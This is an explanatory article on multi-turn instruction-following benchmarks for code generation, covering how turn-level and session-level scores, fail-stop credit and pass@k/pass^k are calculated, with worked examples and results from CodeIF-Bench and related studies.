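# Instruction-following benchmarks for multi-round code generation: what turn scores and session scores measure

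## Coding over several turns and how it is tested

A multi-turn coding benchmark is a standard test for language models that write software. The model receives a series of instructions about one program, and testers check which of them its code satisfies. A turn, which many papers call a round, is one instruction and the model's full response to it. A session is the whole series of turns on one task. Researchers build these benchmarks because developers seldom get the program they want from a single request, and because a model can undo earlier correct work while carrying out the latest request.

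The first release of GitHub Copilot, in 2021, only completed code as a programmer typed. Later versions, and editors such as Cursor, let programmers discuss the code with an assistant. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 11,579 of these conversations, which 899 developers had stored in public code repositories. Few developers set out the complete task at the start. The opening message framed the job, and later messages responded to the assistant's output or to what had broken. Most sessions were short, but a minority involved long stretches of refinement. The sample leans towards personal projects (67% of the repositories had a single contributor), so habits in large teams may differ.

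### One function, three questions

*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with an example. A developer asks for a function that removes from one string every character that occurs in a second string. The model writes it, and the developer then asks for the removal to ignore case. The model converts the entire string to lowercase, which makes the comparison easy but also changes letters that should have stayed as they were. The developer objects, but the next version still does not fix the problem.

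Programmers catch mistakes like this with unit tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. The character-removal task also appears in MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), an older benchmark, and *Eval*, a Hugging Face dataset that reprints MBPP problems, contains this test for it:

```python
assert remove_dirty_chars("probasscurve", "pros") == "bacuve"
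```

The function has to take out every p, r, o and s. If it returns anything other than "bacuve", the test fails. The input has no capitals in it, however, so a function that lowercases everything passes as easily as one that does not. Suppose a tester adds two more calls, this time with capitals:

| Input strings | First version returns | Lowercasing version returns | Developer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
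| "probasscurve", "pros" | "bacuve" | "bacuve" | "bacuve" |
| "ProBassCurve", "pros" | "PBaCuve" | "bacuve" | "BaCuve" |
| "Hello", "l" | "Heo" | "heo" | "Heo" |

The lowercasing version passes the MBPP test, so it runs and solves the basic task. It doesn't follow the newest instruction, because it removes the capital P as the developer asked but also makes the B and the C lowercase. It no longer follows the earlier instruction either. The call with "Hello" has nothing to do with ignoring case, and the first version handled it correctly, but the new version makes the H lowercase. Programmers call this a regression, meaning that a later edit has broken behaviour that worked before. The fix is a small change: the function should compare lowercase copies of the characters and return the originals.

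Older benchmarks measured only whether the code works. HumanEval and MBPP, both from 2021, consist of separate short Python problems. A HumanEval problem gives the model the opening line of a function and a description of its purpose. The model writes the rest, and a set of tests checks the result. MBPP has around 1,000 problems, each with a description, a reference solution and three automated tests. According to Google Research's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)*, its designers meant the problems for entry-level programmers. In both benchmarks, each problem ends after the tests run, so the model has no earlier instruction to break.

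MBPP has known faults even as a test of whether code works. Uniyal, Singh and colleagues point out in *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* that the exact wording of MBPP's problems appears in companies' training data, so a model may have been trained on the problems it is tested on. They also found that the tests match the written instructions poorly.

Even with a single prompt, testers can check separately whether code works and whether it follows instructions. *IFEvalCode* (2025) does this for 1,600 samples in seven programming languages, using one test function for correctness and another for instruction-following. Across more than 40 models, instruction-following lagged far behind correctness. A single-prompt test cannot show, however, whether a model keeps following an instruction after receiving five more.

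### Instructions that a program can check

To score a session automatically, testers need a separate check for each instruction. Wang and colleagues call an instruction verifiable if a test can establish objectively, and independently of the other instructions, whether it was fulfilled. "Ignore case when removing characters" is verifiable, but "Make the code more elegant" is verifiable only if someone first decides what counts as elegant.

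Constraints are instructions about how the model should write the code or carry out the work, rather than what the program must do. A developer might want a type annotation on every parameter, no new libraries, or no changes to a certain file. Tang and colleagues found developers setting explicit limits of this sort on what an assistant could do on its own initiative. Constraints are awkward to test because, for example, a function returns the same answers with or without type annotations. The checker has to read the source code or, for a rule about conduct, the record of what the model did.

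*CodeIF-Bench* includes instructions about annotations and coding standards, whereas the tests in *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examine only behaviour. They run the finished program and compare outputs, without checking function names or how the model has arranged its files. Two models can therefore solve a task in quite different ways and both pass, but a model could also ignore a request about coding style without losing a point.

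### From a chat model to a coding agent

In the character-removal example, the model's output is text. The developer reads the new function, copies it into a file and runs it. A coding agent does much of this work itself. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes an agent as able to inspect files, plan changes, edit several components, execute commands and run tests.

A language model cannot open a file on its own. It relies on a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, files and tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness performs the action and returns the result to the model as text. To keep conditions equal, Shen and colleagues ran all the models in their study in one harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model a command line inside an isolated computing environment. The same model might score differently in another harness, so a coding agent's result reflects both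 the model and the harness.

A single turn can involve a lot of work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 real agent sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or about thirteen prompts per session and nine tool calls per prompt. More than 45% of the calls were shell commands, mostly for file handling and version control. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted 55 minutes or more.

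Those users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its output on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The exact rates may not carry over to other users, because a language model labelled the pushback and all the developers had opted in to public logging of their sessions. Still, correcting the agent is almost certainly an ordinary part of the work.

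Mistakes also last longer in a project than in a chat. If a chat model lowercases a string by mistake, its next reply can remove the error by replacing the whole function. Shen and colleagues argue that an agent's decisions become part of file layouts, data formats and links between components, and that later work has to build on them. Suppose an agent used the same faulty function to clean a customer list, saved the result, and wrote two more functions that expect lowercase names. To fix the mistake, it would have to correct the original line and also find everything that depended on it.

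### Additions, corrections and conflicts

Shen and colleagues sort the instructions in their benchmark into three types by how they affect earlier work. An extension adds a capability without changing existing behaviour. A correction changes behaviour established in an earlier turn but keeps the core assumptions. A conflict overturns a core assumption, so the model has to restructure its earlier code. One message can combine several types.

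In their 15-turn example, which mixes these types, the agent builds a command-line tool that reads tables of data, transforms them and records what it did. In turn 5 the user asks for a new command, which is an addition, and for a different kind of checksum, the short code that reveals whether a file has changed. The checksum request is a conflict because the old checksums were in separate files and the new ones must go into a central list, the manifest. In turn 7 the user makes a correction, asking that the tool stop recording directory scans as input data. In turn 10 the user replaces one field of the manifest with two differently named ones. A tool that still writes the old field now fails, although the same output was correct one turn earlier.

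At any given moment, the code must satisfy only the active requirements, which are those the user has given and has not since withdrawn or replaced. After every turn, Shen and colleagues run tests for all the active requirements together. When an instruction replaces an earlier one, they remove the checks for the old behaviour and write checks for the new. In four of their 26 tasks, the lasting requirements are in a project document, and the user may say only that the document has been updated.

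By these definitions the request for case-insensitive removal is a correction, even if it feels like a new feature. The first version of the function kept the capital P in "ProBassCurve", and the new version has to remove it. Any test that had recorded "PBaCuve" as the right answer would need replacing. The developer's later objection to the lowercasing is a different matter. It adds nothing to the active requirements and takes nothing away; it repeats one that the model has missed. (*SWE-chat* uses "correction" more loosely, for a type of pushback against an agent's output.)

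Conflicting instructions make scoring harder, and not every benchmark includes them. If the user first asks for SHA-256 checksums and later asks for BLAKE2b checksums instead, no program can pass both tests, so requiring both would lower every model's score equally. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by arranging their instructions in sequences chosen not to conflict, with the type most likely to interfere with the others placed last. Shen and colleagues included at least one correction and one conflict in every task, which required them to rewrite the tests.

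That may be more conflict than most developers introduce. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers", people who redirect the goal partway through, in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. Users with a steady goal who kept correcting the details were far more common. But the labels describe whole sessions, and a user with a steady goal can still reverse a smaller decision, such as a file format.

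### Scripted and responsive instructions

Testers also have to decide where the next instruction comes from. In a scripted session, which *CodeIF-Bench* calls a static conversation, they write the instructions in advance and give every model the same ones in the same order. This makes the results easy to compare. But after the lowercasing mistake, a scripted session might continue with a request to raise an error when the input is not a string, whereas a real developer would probably have complained about the mistake first.

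Alternatively, each message can depend on what the model has just done. In the dynamic conversations of *CodeIF-Bench*, tests run after each reply. If the code fails, the model receives feedback and another attempt; otherwise, a program picks an instruction that the current code does not yet satisfy. Other benchmarks use a simulated user, typically a second language model playing the developer. *UserSWE* (2026), a set of 72 tasks for coding agents, bases its simulated user's personas on real development conversations.

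*EVOCODE-BENCH* falls in between, since its instructions are fixed but the next one arrives only if the code has passed every test so far. Responsive instructions make the conversation more like ordinary work but harder to keep the same across models. One model gets the case-insensitive removal right and moves on to a new feature, while another spends that turn on a reminder to leave the remaining letters alone. By the fifth turn the two may have received quite different requests, which may explain part of any gap between their scores.

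## How turn scores and session scores are calculated

Suppose a developer builds the character-removal function over four turns. In turn 1, the developer asks for the function itself; in turn 2, for an error whenever either input is not a string; in turn 3, for an optional list of characters that the function must never remove; and in turn 4, for a type annotation on every parameter. The model follows each new instruction when it is given. But when it rewrites the function in turn 3, it leaves out the input check from turn 2 and never restores it. No instruction replaces an earlier one, so all four stay active to the end.

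If a tester reruns the tests for all the instructions so far after every turn, the results look like this:

| | Basic removal | Input check | Protected characters | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After turn 1 | pass | | | |
| After turn 2 | pass | pass | | |
| After turn 3 | pass | fail | pass | |
| After turn 4 | pass | fail | pass | pass |

### Six scores from one set of results

Let x(i, t) equal 1 if the code after turn t passes the test for instruction i, and 0 if it fails. For a session of n turns in which every instruction stays active, the scores are:

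| Score | Formula | Result in this session |
|---|---|---|
| Current-turn score | [x(1,1) + x(2,2) + … + x(n,n)] ÷ n | 100% |
| Cumulative fraction at turn t | [x(1,t) + x(2,t) + … + x(t,t)] ÷ t | 100%, 100%, 67%, 75% (average 85.4%) |
| Strict cumulative score at turn t | x(1,t) × x(2,t) × … × x(t,t) | 1, 1, 0, 0 (average 50%) |
| Fail-stop credit | turns before the first strict score of 0 ÷ n | 50% |
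| Whole-session success | strict cumulative score at turn n | 0 |
| Forgetting rate at turn t | instructions satisfied earlier that fail now ÷ instructions satisfied earlier | 1/2 at turn 3, 1/3 at turn 4 |

Testers average these values across sessions, so the strict cumulative score at turn 3 is the share of sessions whose code satisfies everything the user has asked for by turn 3. Tests for instructions the user has withdrawn or replaced by then don't count.

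The current-turn score uses only the last result in each row of the first table. Those are all passes, so the score doesn't show that the input check is gone. The cumulative fraction falls in turn 3 but rises again in turn 4, even though the model has repaired nothing, because one more success makes the old failure a smaller part of the total. The forgetting rate improves from 1/2 to 1/3 for the same reason. It also has to be read alongside the current-turn score, since a model that never follows an instruction has nothing to forget. The strict cumulative score has the opposite weakness, because it is 0 whether the code breaks one requirement or all four.

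Wang and colleagues call the current-turn score "instruction accuracy", the cumulative fraction "conversation accuracy" and the forgetting rate the "instruction forgetting ratio". *CodeMEM* (2026), which tests a memory system for coding models, reuses their definitions. At turn 8, the cumulative fraction must be at least one eighth of the current-turn score, because every session that passes the newest test has passed at least one of its eight tests. In Wang and colleagues' scripted repository tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the eighth instruction 55% of the time, so its cumulative fraction should be at least 6.9%, but the published conversation accuracy is 0. The table's figures therefore cannot be the cumulative fraction that the paper defines, and are most likely the strict cumulative score.

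Another family of scores uses the same tests for the whole session. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) rerun the tests for the original problem after every turn. The regression pass rate is the share of these tests that pass. A task's degradation is the last turn's rate minus the first turn's, and the degradation rate is the share of tasks for which this difference is negative. The survival rate is the share of tasks solved perfectly in turn 1 that still pass at least half the tests.

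This method detects damage to the original function, but not to anything the user added later. In the four-turn example, the regression pass rate would stay at 100% because the original tests don't cover non-string inputs.

### Two meanings of session success

A session can count as successful in two senses: the model passed every turn when the developer requested it, or the final code satisfies all the active requirements. The example succeeds in the first sense and fails in the second. The reverse can happen when the model repairs an earlier mistake. If it misses the input check in turn 2 but adds it while working on turn 3, it has failed a turn, but the final code still satisfies all the active requirements.

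| | Check lost in turn 3 | Check lost in turn 3, restored in turn 4 | Check missed in turn 2, added in turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-turn score | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Average cumulative fraction | 85.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Fail-stop credit | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Newest instruction followed in every turn | yes | yes | no |
| Final code satisfies everything | no | yes | yes |

The session in the last column has the lowest current-turn score and the lowest fail-stop credit of the three, but its final code is correct. A developer who cares only about the finished program would prefer it to the session in the first column, but one who releases the code after every turn might not, because the function lacked a required check for part of the session.

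Some benchmarks check each turn against more than the newest instruction. *CAPITU* (2026), which tests instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese conversations rather than in code, counts a conversation as accurate only if every turn satisfies all the constraints that apply to it. All three sessions in the table fail by that rule. A conversation with a failed turn still fails if a later turn fixes the error, although the fix would restore whole-session success.

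Under fail-stop scoring the distinction disappears. The tester checks all the active requirements after each turn and ends the session at the first failure, so any session that reaches the end has passed every check along the way and also finishes with correct code. Repairs never happen, because the model gets no further turns in which to make them. (The fail-stop credit in the table is what each session would earn if the tester had stopped it.)

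Shen and colleagues considered letting agents continue after a failure but decided against it because a broken build or a corrupted data format can spoil every later turn. A tester could not then tell whether the agent had misunderstood the new instruction or was struggling with the effects of the earlier failure. They accept that fail-stop scoring may underrate agents that would have recovered. It is probably too harsh for settings where a developer sees the error and asks for a fix.

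Unlike whole-session success, fail-stop credit distinguishes an early failure from a late one. *CodeFlowBench* (2025) uses a similar measure for programs built up function by function. Its Pass Turn is the number of the turn at which a model fails, and the benchmark averages it separately for problems of different lengths.

### Averaging over turns or over tasks

Even within one session, the score depends on how results are averaged. In the first example, the cumulative fraction averages 85.4% if each turn counts equally. If each test counts equally, the result is 80%, because eight of the ten tests passed. The tester ran one test after turn 1 and four after turn 4, so counting tests equally gives more weight to the later turns, which contain the failure.

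The same choice arises with tasks of different lengths. Suppose an agent passes every turn of a five-turn task and the first three turns of a fifteen-turn task. It scores 100% and 20% on the two tasks, so its average over tasks is 60%. Its average over turns is 40%, because it passed eight of the twenty turns. Averaging over turns gives the long task three times the weight of the short one, and agents tend to do worse on long tasks under fail-stop scoring.

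Both methods are reasonable, but a comparison between scores should use only one of them. Shen and colleagues average over tasks for their main multi-turn score, MT@4, and over turns for SR, the single-turn score they compare it with. Some of the difference between MT@4 and SR could therefore come from the averaging method.

Scores for individual turns have a related problem, because short tasks drop out of the average at later turns. All 26 tasks in the benchmark have a fifth turn, but only 17 have an eighth, five have a tenth and two have a fifteenth. The average pass rate falls to 7.7% at turn 11 and then rises to 11.5% at turn 15. Under fail-stop scoring, an agent that fails one turn cannot pass a later one, so the pass rate for a fixed set of tasks cannot rise. The increase is due only to the shorter tasks dropping out.

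### How turn rates compound

A model can have a high turn score but a low session score because each session has many turns it could fail. Suppose a model passes 95% of turns and each session has eight turns. If failing one turn doesn't change the chance of failing the others, the chance of passing all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Real turns are seldom independent, so the turn rate gives only a range for the share of sessions that pass every turn. Suppose 100 sessions have eight turns each and five sessions fail at each turn, for 40 failures in total. If the same five sessions fail every time, the other 95 pass every turn. If each failure falls in a different session, only 60 do. A turn rate of 95% is therefore compatible with anywhere from 60% to 95% of sessions passing every turn. In general, with a turn rate of p over n turns, that share is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero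 if that is negative.

Requirements within a single turn compound in the same way. In *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each turn of an agent session has about 13 constraints on average. The best model, GLM-5.2, satisfied 80.4% of constraints (CSR) but satisfied every constraint in only 12.7% of turns (C-ISR). If constraints failed independently, that second figure would be about 6%. The actual rate is about twice as high, which suggests that failures cluster in certain turns.

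*SWE-IF* (2025) describes the chance of satisfying every instruction as declining exponentially, because each added instruction multiplies it by another probability. The multiplication is always valid if each probability is the chance of satisfying an instruction given that the model has satisfied all the earlier ones. However, the decline is exponential only if that probability stays the same from one instruction to the next, and clustering tends to make it rise as instructions are added.

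Fail-stop credit falls less steeply than the completion rate because an agent keeps credit for the turns before its first failure. With independent turns and a pass rate of p, the expected credit over n turns is (p + p² + … + pⁿ) ÷ n. For a model that passes 90% of turns, the results are:

| Turns in the session | Turn pass rate | Expected fail-stop credit | Sessions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
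| 5 | 90% | 74% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 15 | 90% | 48% | 21% |

The model is equally reliable in every row. Only the session length changes, so fail-stop scores from benchmarks with different session lengths are not directly comparable.

### Any successful run or all successful runs

Language models normally choose their output partly at random, so the same agent may complete a session on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore often run a task several times. They can give credit if any of k runs succeeds, usually written pass@k, or only if all k succeed, written pass^k. Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, where consistency matters more than an occasional success.

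If a single run succeeds 50% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or 6%. The first figure is relevant if someone can check the results and keep the best one, and the second is relevant if a developer needs the agent to work every time. The same calculation applies to sessions. The model in the table above completes 35% of ten-turn sessions. With four independent attempts at each session, it would succeed at least once 82% of the time and all four times less than 2% of the time.

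In practice, testers have to estimate the true success rate. If c of n runs on a task succeed, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With two successes in four runs, only one of the six possible pairs contains two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 1/6, or about 17%. Squaring the observed success rate of 50% would give 25%, which is too high on average because it can count the same successful run twice. The estimate for pass@k is one minus the share of k-run selections that contain only failures, which gives 5/6 in this example.

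The order of the steps also matters. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) calculate these measures for each task before averaging them in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves another. Its mean success rate is 50%, and extra runs don't change the result on either task, so pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%. Putting the mean into the formulas would give 94% for pass@4 and 6% for pass^4. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that such differences between tasks always raise the all-runs rate and lower the any-run rate compared with the rates calculated from the mean.

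The effect can be large. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted each of 32 easy tasks three times and succeeded in 39.6% of runs. If every run had an independent 39.6% chance of success, we would expect at least one success on 78% of tasks and three successes on 6%. The actual figures were 56% and 22%. Much of the variation came from differences between tasks the model could solve and tasks it couldn't, and less came from luck between runs.

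Shen and colleagues combine the any-run rule with fail-stop scoring. They credit a turn if any of four attempts passes it. Because each attempt counts only up to its first failure, the combined score is that of the attempt that lasted longest. At turn 3, at least one attempt was still passing in 26.9% of cases, but all four were still passing in only 7.7%. The pass rate for a user who runs the agent once should fall between the two.

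Many papers provide neither figure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that authors often report only the single-run success rate, too often estimate it from one run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

### Falling scores and worsening models

A model with the same 90% chance of passing every turn completes only 35% of ten-turn sessions, even though it does no worse on turn 10 than on turn 1. A gap between turn scores and session scores therefore doesn't prove that models get worse as a session goes on.

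Under fail-stop or strict scoring, a pass rate that falls from turn to turn does not by itself show that models fail more often at later turns. In the results of Shen and colleagues, the average pass rate drops from 46.7% at turn 1 to 36.4%, 26.9%, 22.8% and 21.3% over the next four turns. Dividing each rate by the one before gives the share of cases that passed a turn after passing every earlier one, which was 78%, 74%, 85% and 93%. These cases failed less often at turn 5 (7%) than at turn 2 (22%).

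This can happen even if the agents don't improve. Suppose half of all sessions are easy, with a fixed 99% chance of passing each turn, and half are hard, with a fixed 70% chance. The hard sessions tend to fail earlier, so easy ones make up a growing share of the remaining sessions, and the pass rate among those climbs from 84.5% at turn 1 to 93% at turn 5. A model that was getting worse could look steady for the same reason.

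Researchers have met this problem when measuring how AI agents perform on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate would decline exponentially with task length. Ord later concluded from new curves of success rate against task length that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't establish whether the risk falls. A curve of the usual shape, if it declines gently enough, can result from a constant, falling or rising risk within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

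Repeated runs can help show whether the risk of failure per minute changes with task length. If that risk is constant, two runs of a ten-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of a twenty-minute task, because the total risk is the same. If both short runs succeed more often than that, the risk per minute probably rises with length. In coding sessions, one could compare two five-turn runs with one ten-turn run.

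The comparison depends on two assumptions, that runs of any given task are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued. Under these assumptions, Zhao finds signs of rising risk for five leading models in one set of results from the evaluator METR, but in a newer set the finding depends on how METR obtained the human times. The signs could also mean that human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations.

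*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares success rates on long tasks with predictions based on short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If the risk of a mistake stayed constant, it would complete 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to errors that persist once an agent has made them. But what happens after a first mistake can't change how many runs contain no mistakes, so the first mistake must have become more likely, either because the agent got worse or because the task got harder. Across all ten models, though, the average fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the third or so that constant risk would predict.

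Measurements of individual steps are more direct. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Each run includes both early and late steps, so a changing mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the drop. But the later steps may have been harder, and some were probably wrong only because they built on an earlier error.

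## Scripted conversations with a test for each instruction

In Wang and colleagues' *CodeIF-Bench*, every instruction in a session has its own test. The benchmark contains 124 Python tasks and 964 verifiable instructions. Fifty of the tasks come from MBPP and 74 from DevEval, a collection of functions from real software projects. Seventy tasks are standalone functions that need only Python's standard library. Another 40 are repository tasks that depend on other code in the same file, and the remaining 14 also depend on code in other files. Most models failed the 14 hardest tasks in preliminary trials, so the published results cover the other 110.

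### Instructions from code review

The instructions imitate code review. Wang and colleagues selected 500 varied, real review comments, and GPT-4o turned each into a general requirement. Two software engineers then removed requirements that couldn't be tested and merged similar ones, which left nine types. Some concern behaviour, such as handling exceptions, respecting conditions on inputs and outputs, or extending what the function can do. Others concern the code itself, such as annotation coverage and coding standards. Two types apply only to repository tasks and concern whether the new code uses the relevant parts of the project and whether it uses them correctly.

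GPT-4o also wrote the specific instructions and their tests, seven for each standalone function and nine for each repository task. Two developers with more than four years of Python experience each checked them for vague wording, conflicts with the original task and tests that didn't verify the instruction. More than 55% of the samples needed changes, so a benchmark that used model-written tests without a similar check would probably contain many faulty ones. The developers' agreement was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled unclear cases by discussion.

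With the original task as turn 1, a scripted session takes eight turns for a standalone function and ten for a repository task.

### Results turn by turn

Wang and colleagues tested seven models from 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the results reveal more about how the scores behave than about what models can do today. The tables below give the results for three of the seven. "Newest" is the current-turn score, and "all" is conversation accuracy, which covers every instruction so far. The results for the 70 standalone functions, in percent, were:

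| Turn | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: newest | all | GPT-4o: newest | all | DeepSeek-V3: newest | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 58.6 |
| 3 | 78.6 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 51.4 | 74.3 | 47.1 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 48.6 | 77.1 | 44.3 | 67.1 | 41.4 |
| 5 | 61.4 | 35.7 | 64.3 | 35.7 | 45.7 | 22.9 |
| 6 | 65.2 | 35.7 | 69.6 | 22.9 | 68.1 | 15.7 |
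| 7 | 49.3 | 19.3 | 44.9 | 10.4 | 37.7 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 26.2 | – | 55.4 | – | 55.4 | – |

The last turn is a request to extend the function, which contradicts some of the earlier instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore leave that turn out of conversation accuracy.

GPT-4o solved the original task 61.4% of the time and followed the sixth instruction 69.6% of the time, so a user who checked only the newest request would have seen no decline by turn 6. Over the same turns, its conversation accuracy fell from 61.4% to 22.9%.

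Conversation accuracy sometimes rose as well. GPT-4o's went from 61.4% in turn 1 to 68.6% in turn 2. If these are strict scores, as they appear to be, at least five functions failed their original tests in turn 1 and passed both sets of tests in turn 2, even though nobody had told the model about the failures. The second instruction may have helped by supplying a detail missing from the original description.

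Conversation accuracy collapsed sooner on the 40 repository tasks:

| Turn | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: newest | all | GPT-4o: newest | all | DeepSeek-V3: newest | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32.5 | 7.5 |
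| 6 | 52.5 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| 9 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 27.5 | – | 12.5 | – | 32.5 | – |

In turn 8, Claude followed the newest instruction in 55% of sessions, but its conversation accuracy was 0. Much of that gap comes from turn 7, when Claude followed the new instruction in only four of the 40 sessions. In the other 36, the turn 8 code could satisfy every instruction so far only if Claude also followed the one it had missed. Conversation accuracy falls by the same amount whether a model never follows an instruction or follows it and later breaks it.

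The forgetting rate separates these cases because it counts only instructions that the code once satisfied. For most models it rose gradually during the session, and it was much higher on repository tasks than on standalone functions. Claude's rate fluctuated, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model sometimes corrected earlier mistakes without feedback.

### Long context, wide edits and hard instructions

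Wang and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to long context, the growing amount of project code and conversation that a model must process at each turn. They also argue that models change more of the code than the new instruction requires and break parts that worked. Lowercasing a whole string to ignore case is one such edit.

The difference between repository tasks and standalone functions fits the long-context explanation. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the initial prompt averaged about 44 tokens (words or parts of words) for a standalone function and 9,600 for a repository task that needed code from the same file. But repository tasks are also harder in other ways, and most models solved fewer of them even in turn 1. Claude scored 60% on both sets in turn 1, but by turn 6 its conversation accuracy was 35.7% on standalone functions and 5% on repository tasks. Even that gap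 may have arisen because the later instructions were harder to carry out in a large project. Wang and colleagues did not vary prompt length while keeping the task the same, so they can't separate these causes.

The fixed order of instructions also makes it hard to separate the effect of an instruction's type from the effect of its position in the session. On standalone functions, scores dropped for most models in turns 5, 7 and 8, which mostly asked for annotations, coding standards or an extension. To compare types directly, Wang and colleagues ran sessions of only two turns, the original task and one instruction. (An earlier version also compared giving an instruction with the task and giving it one turn later.) The same three types again scored poorly on standalone functions, even without other instructions in the conversation, so the drops came at least partly from what the instructions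 asked for. A tester could separate type from position by shuffling the order, so that each type comes early in some sessions and late in others.

Comparing models helps a little because all of them received the same sequence. On repository tasks, Claude recovered from its low score in turn 7, whereas GPT-4o fell from 37.5% in turn 4 to 12.5% in turn 5 and never rose above 20% again. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dropped from 27.5% to 10% in turn 2. These results are consistent with weaker models losing track in longer sessions, but GPT-4o may also have been worse than Claude at the kinds of instruction that came late.

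Wang and colleagues also looked for ways to improve the scores, and in two cases the turn score and the session score moved in opposite directions. They tested OpenCodeInterpreter, a family of models fine-tuned on 68,000 samples of coding dialogue from GPT-4. The table gives averages over the turns for standalone functions:

| Model | Original: newest | Original: all | Fine-tuned: newest | Fine-tuned: all |
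|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 55.7% | 21.6% | 48.6% | 22.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 50.2% | 12.4% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40.7% | 11.8% | 36.3% | 13.2% |

The fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder and the larger CodeLlama followed fewer new instructions than the originals but had slightly higher conversation accuracy. The gains are so small that they may be due to chance. Asking the three original models to reason step by step lowered both averages for each. The drop was slight for DeepSeek-Coder but severe for CodeLlama-7B, whose current-turn score fell from 50.2% to 17.3%.

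### Sessions with feedback

In the feedback version of the benchmark, sessions can last up to 16 turns for standalone functions and 18 for repository tasks.

On standalone functions, Claude's average current-turn score was 51.5% with feedback and 59.9% in scripted sessions. Turns with feedback are harder on average, so the lower score doesn't mean that feedback made Claude worse. The program chooses only instructions that the current code does not satisfy, and it lets the model retry those it fails. In a scripted session, a model can get credit for an instruction that its earlier code already satisfied.

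Average conversation accuracy on standalone functions appeared to improve with feedback, from 44.5% to 63.8% for Claude and from 42.5% to 52.4% for GPT-4o. It fell for two smaller models, from 31.5% to 25.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 38.1% to 31.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Wang and colleagues conclude that models differ in how well they use feedback.

They also report an efficiency score, IFE, which is lower when a model needs more turns to satisfy the same instructions. DeepSeek-V3 had higher conversation accuracy than GPT-4o (56.1% against 52.4%) but needed more turns, so its IFE was slightly lower (39.5% against 40.5%).

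Feedback did not stop models from breaking earlier work. On standalone functions, Claude's forgetting rate passed 40% in turns 13 and 14. For two of the Qwen models, the rate rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues explain that these models could follow few of the new instructions, so most of their later turns were reminders about instructions they had once satisfied.

### Two scales for conversation accuracy

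The reported improvement with feedback may come partly from a change in scoring. Wang and colleagues define conversation accuracy as the cumulative fraction, but Claude's score of 0 on repository tasks in turn 8 is too low to be a cumulative fraction. That score and the other scripted results look like strict cumulative scores.

Every scripted result for the repository tasks is a multiple of 2.5%, or one task out of 40. A cumulative fraction would often fall between these values. For example, a session that satisfied two of its three instructions in turn 3 would add two thirds of 2.5%. For standalone functions, every value up to turn 6 likewise corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 70.

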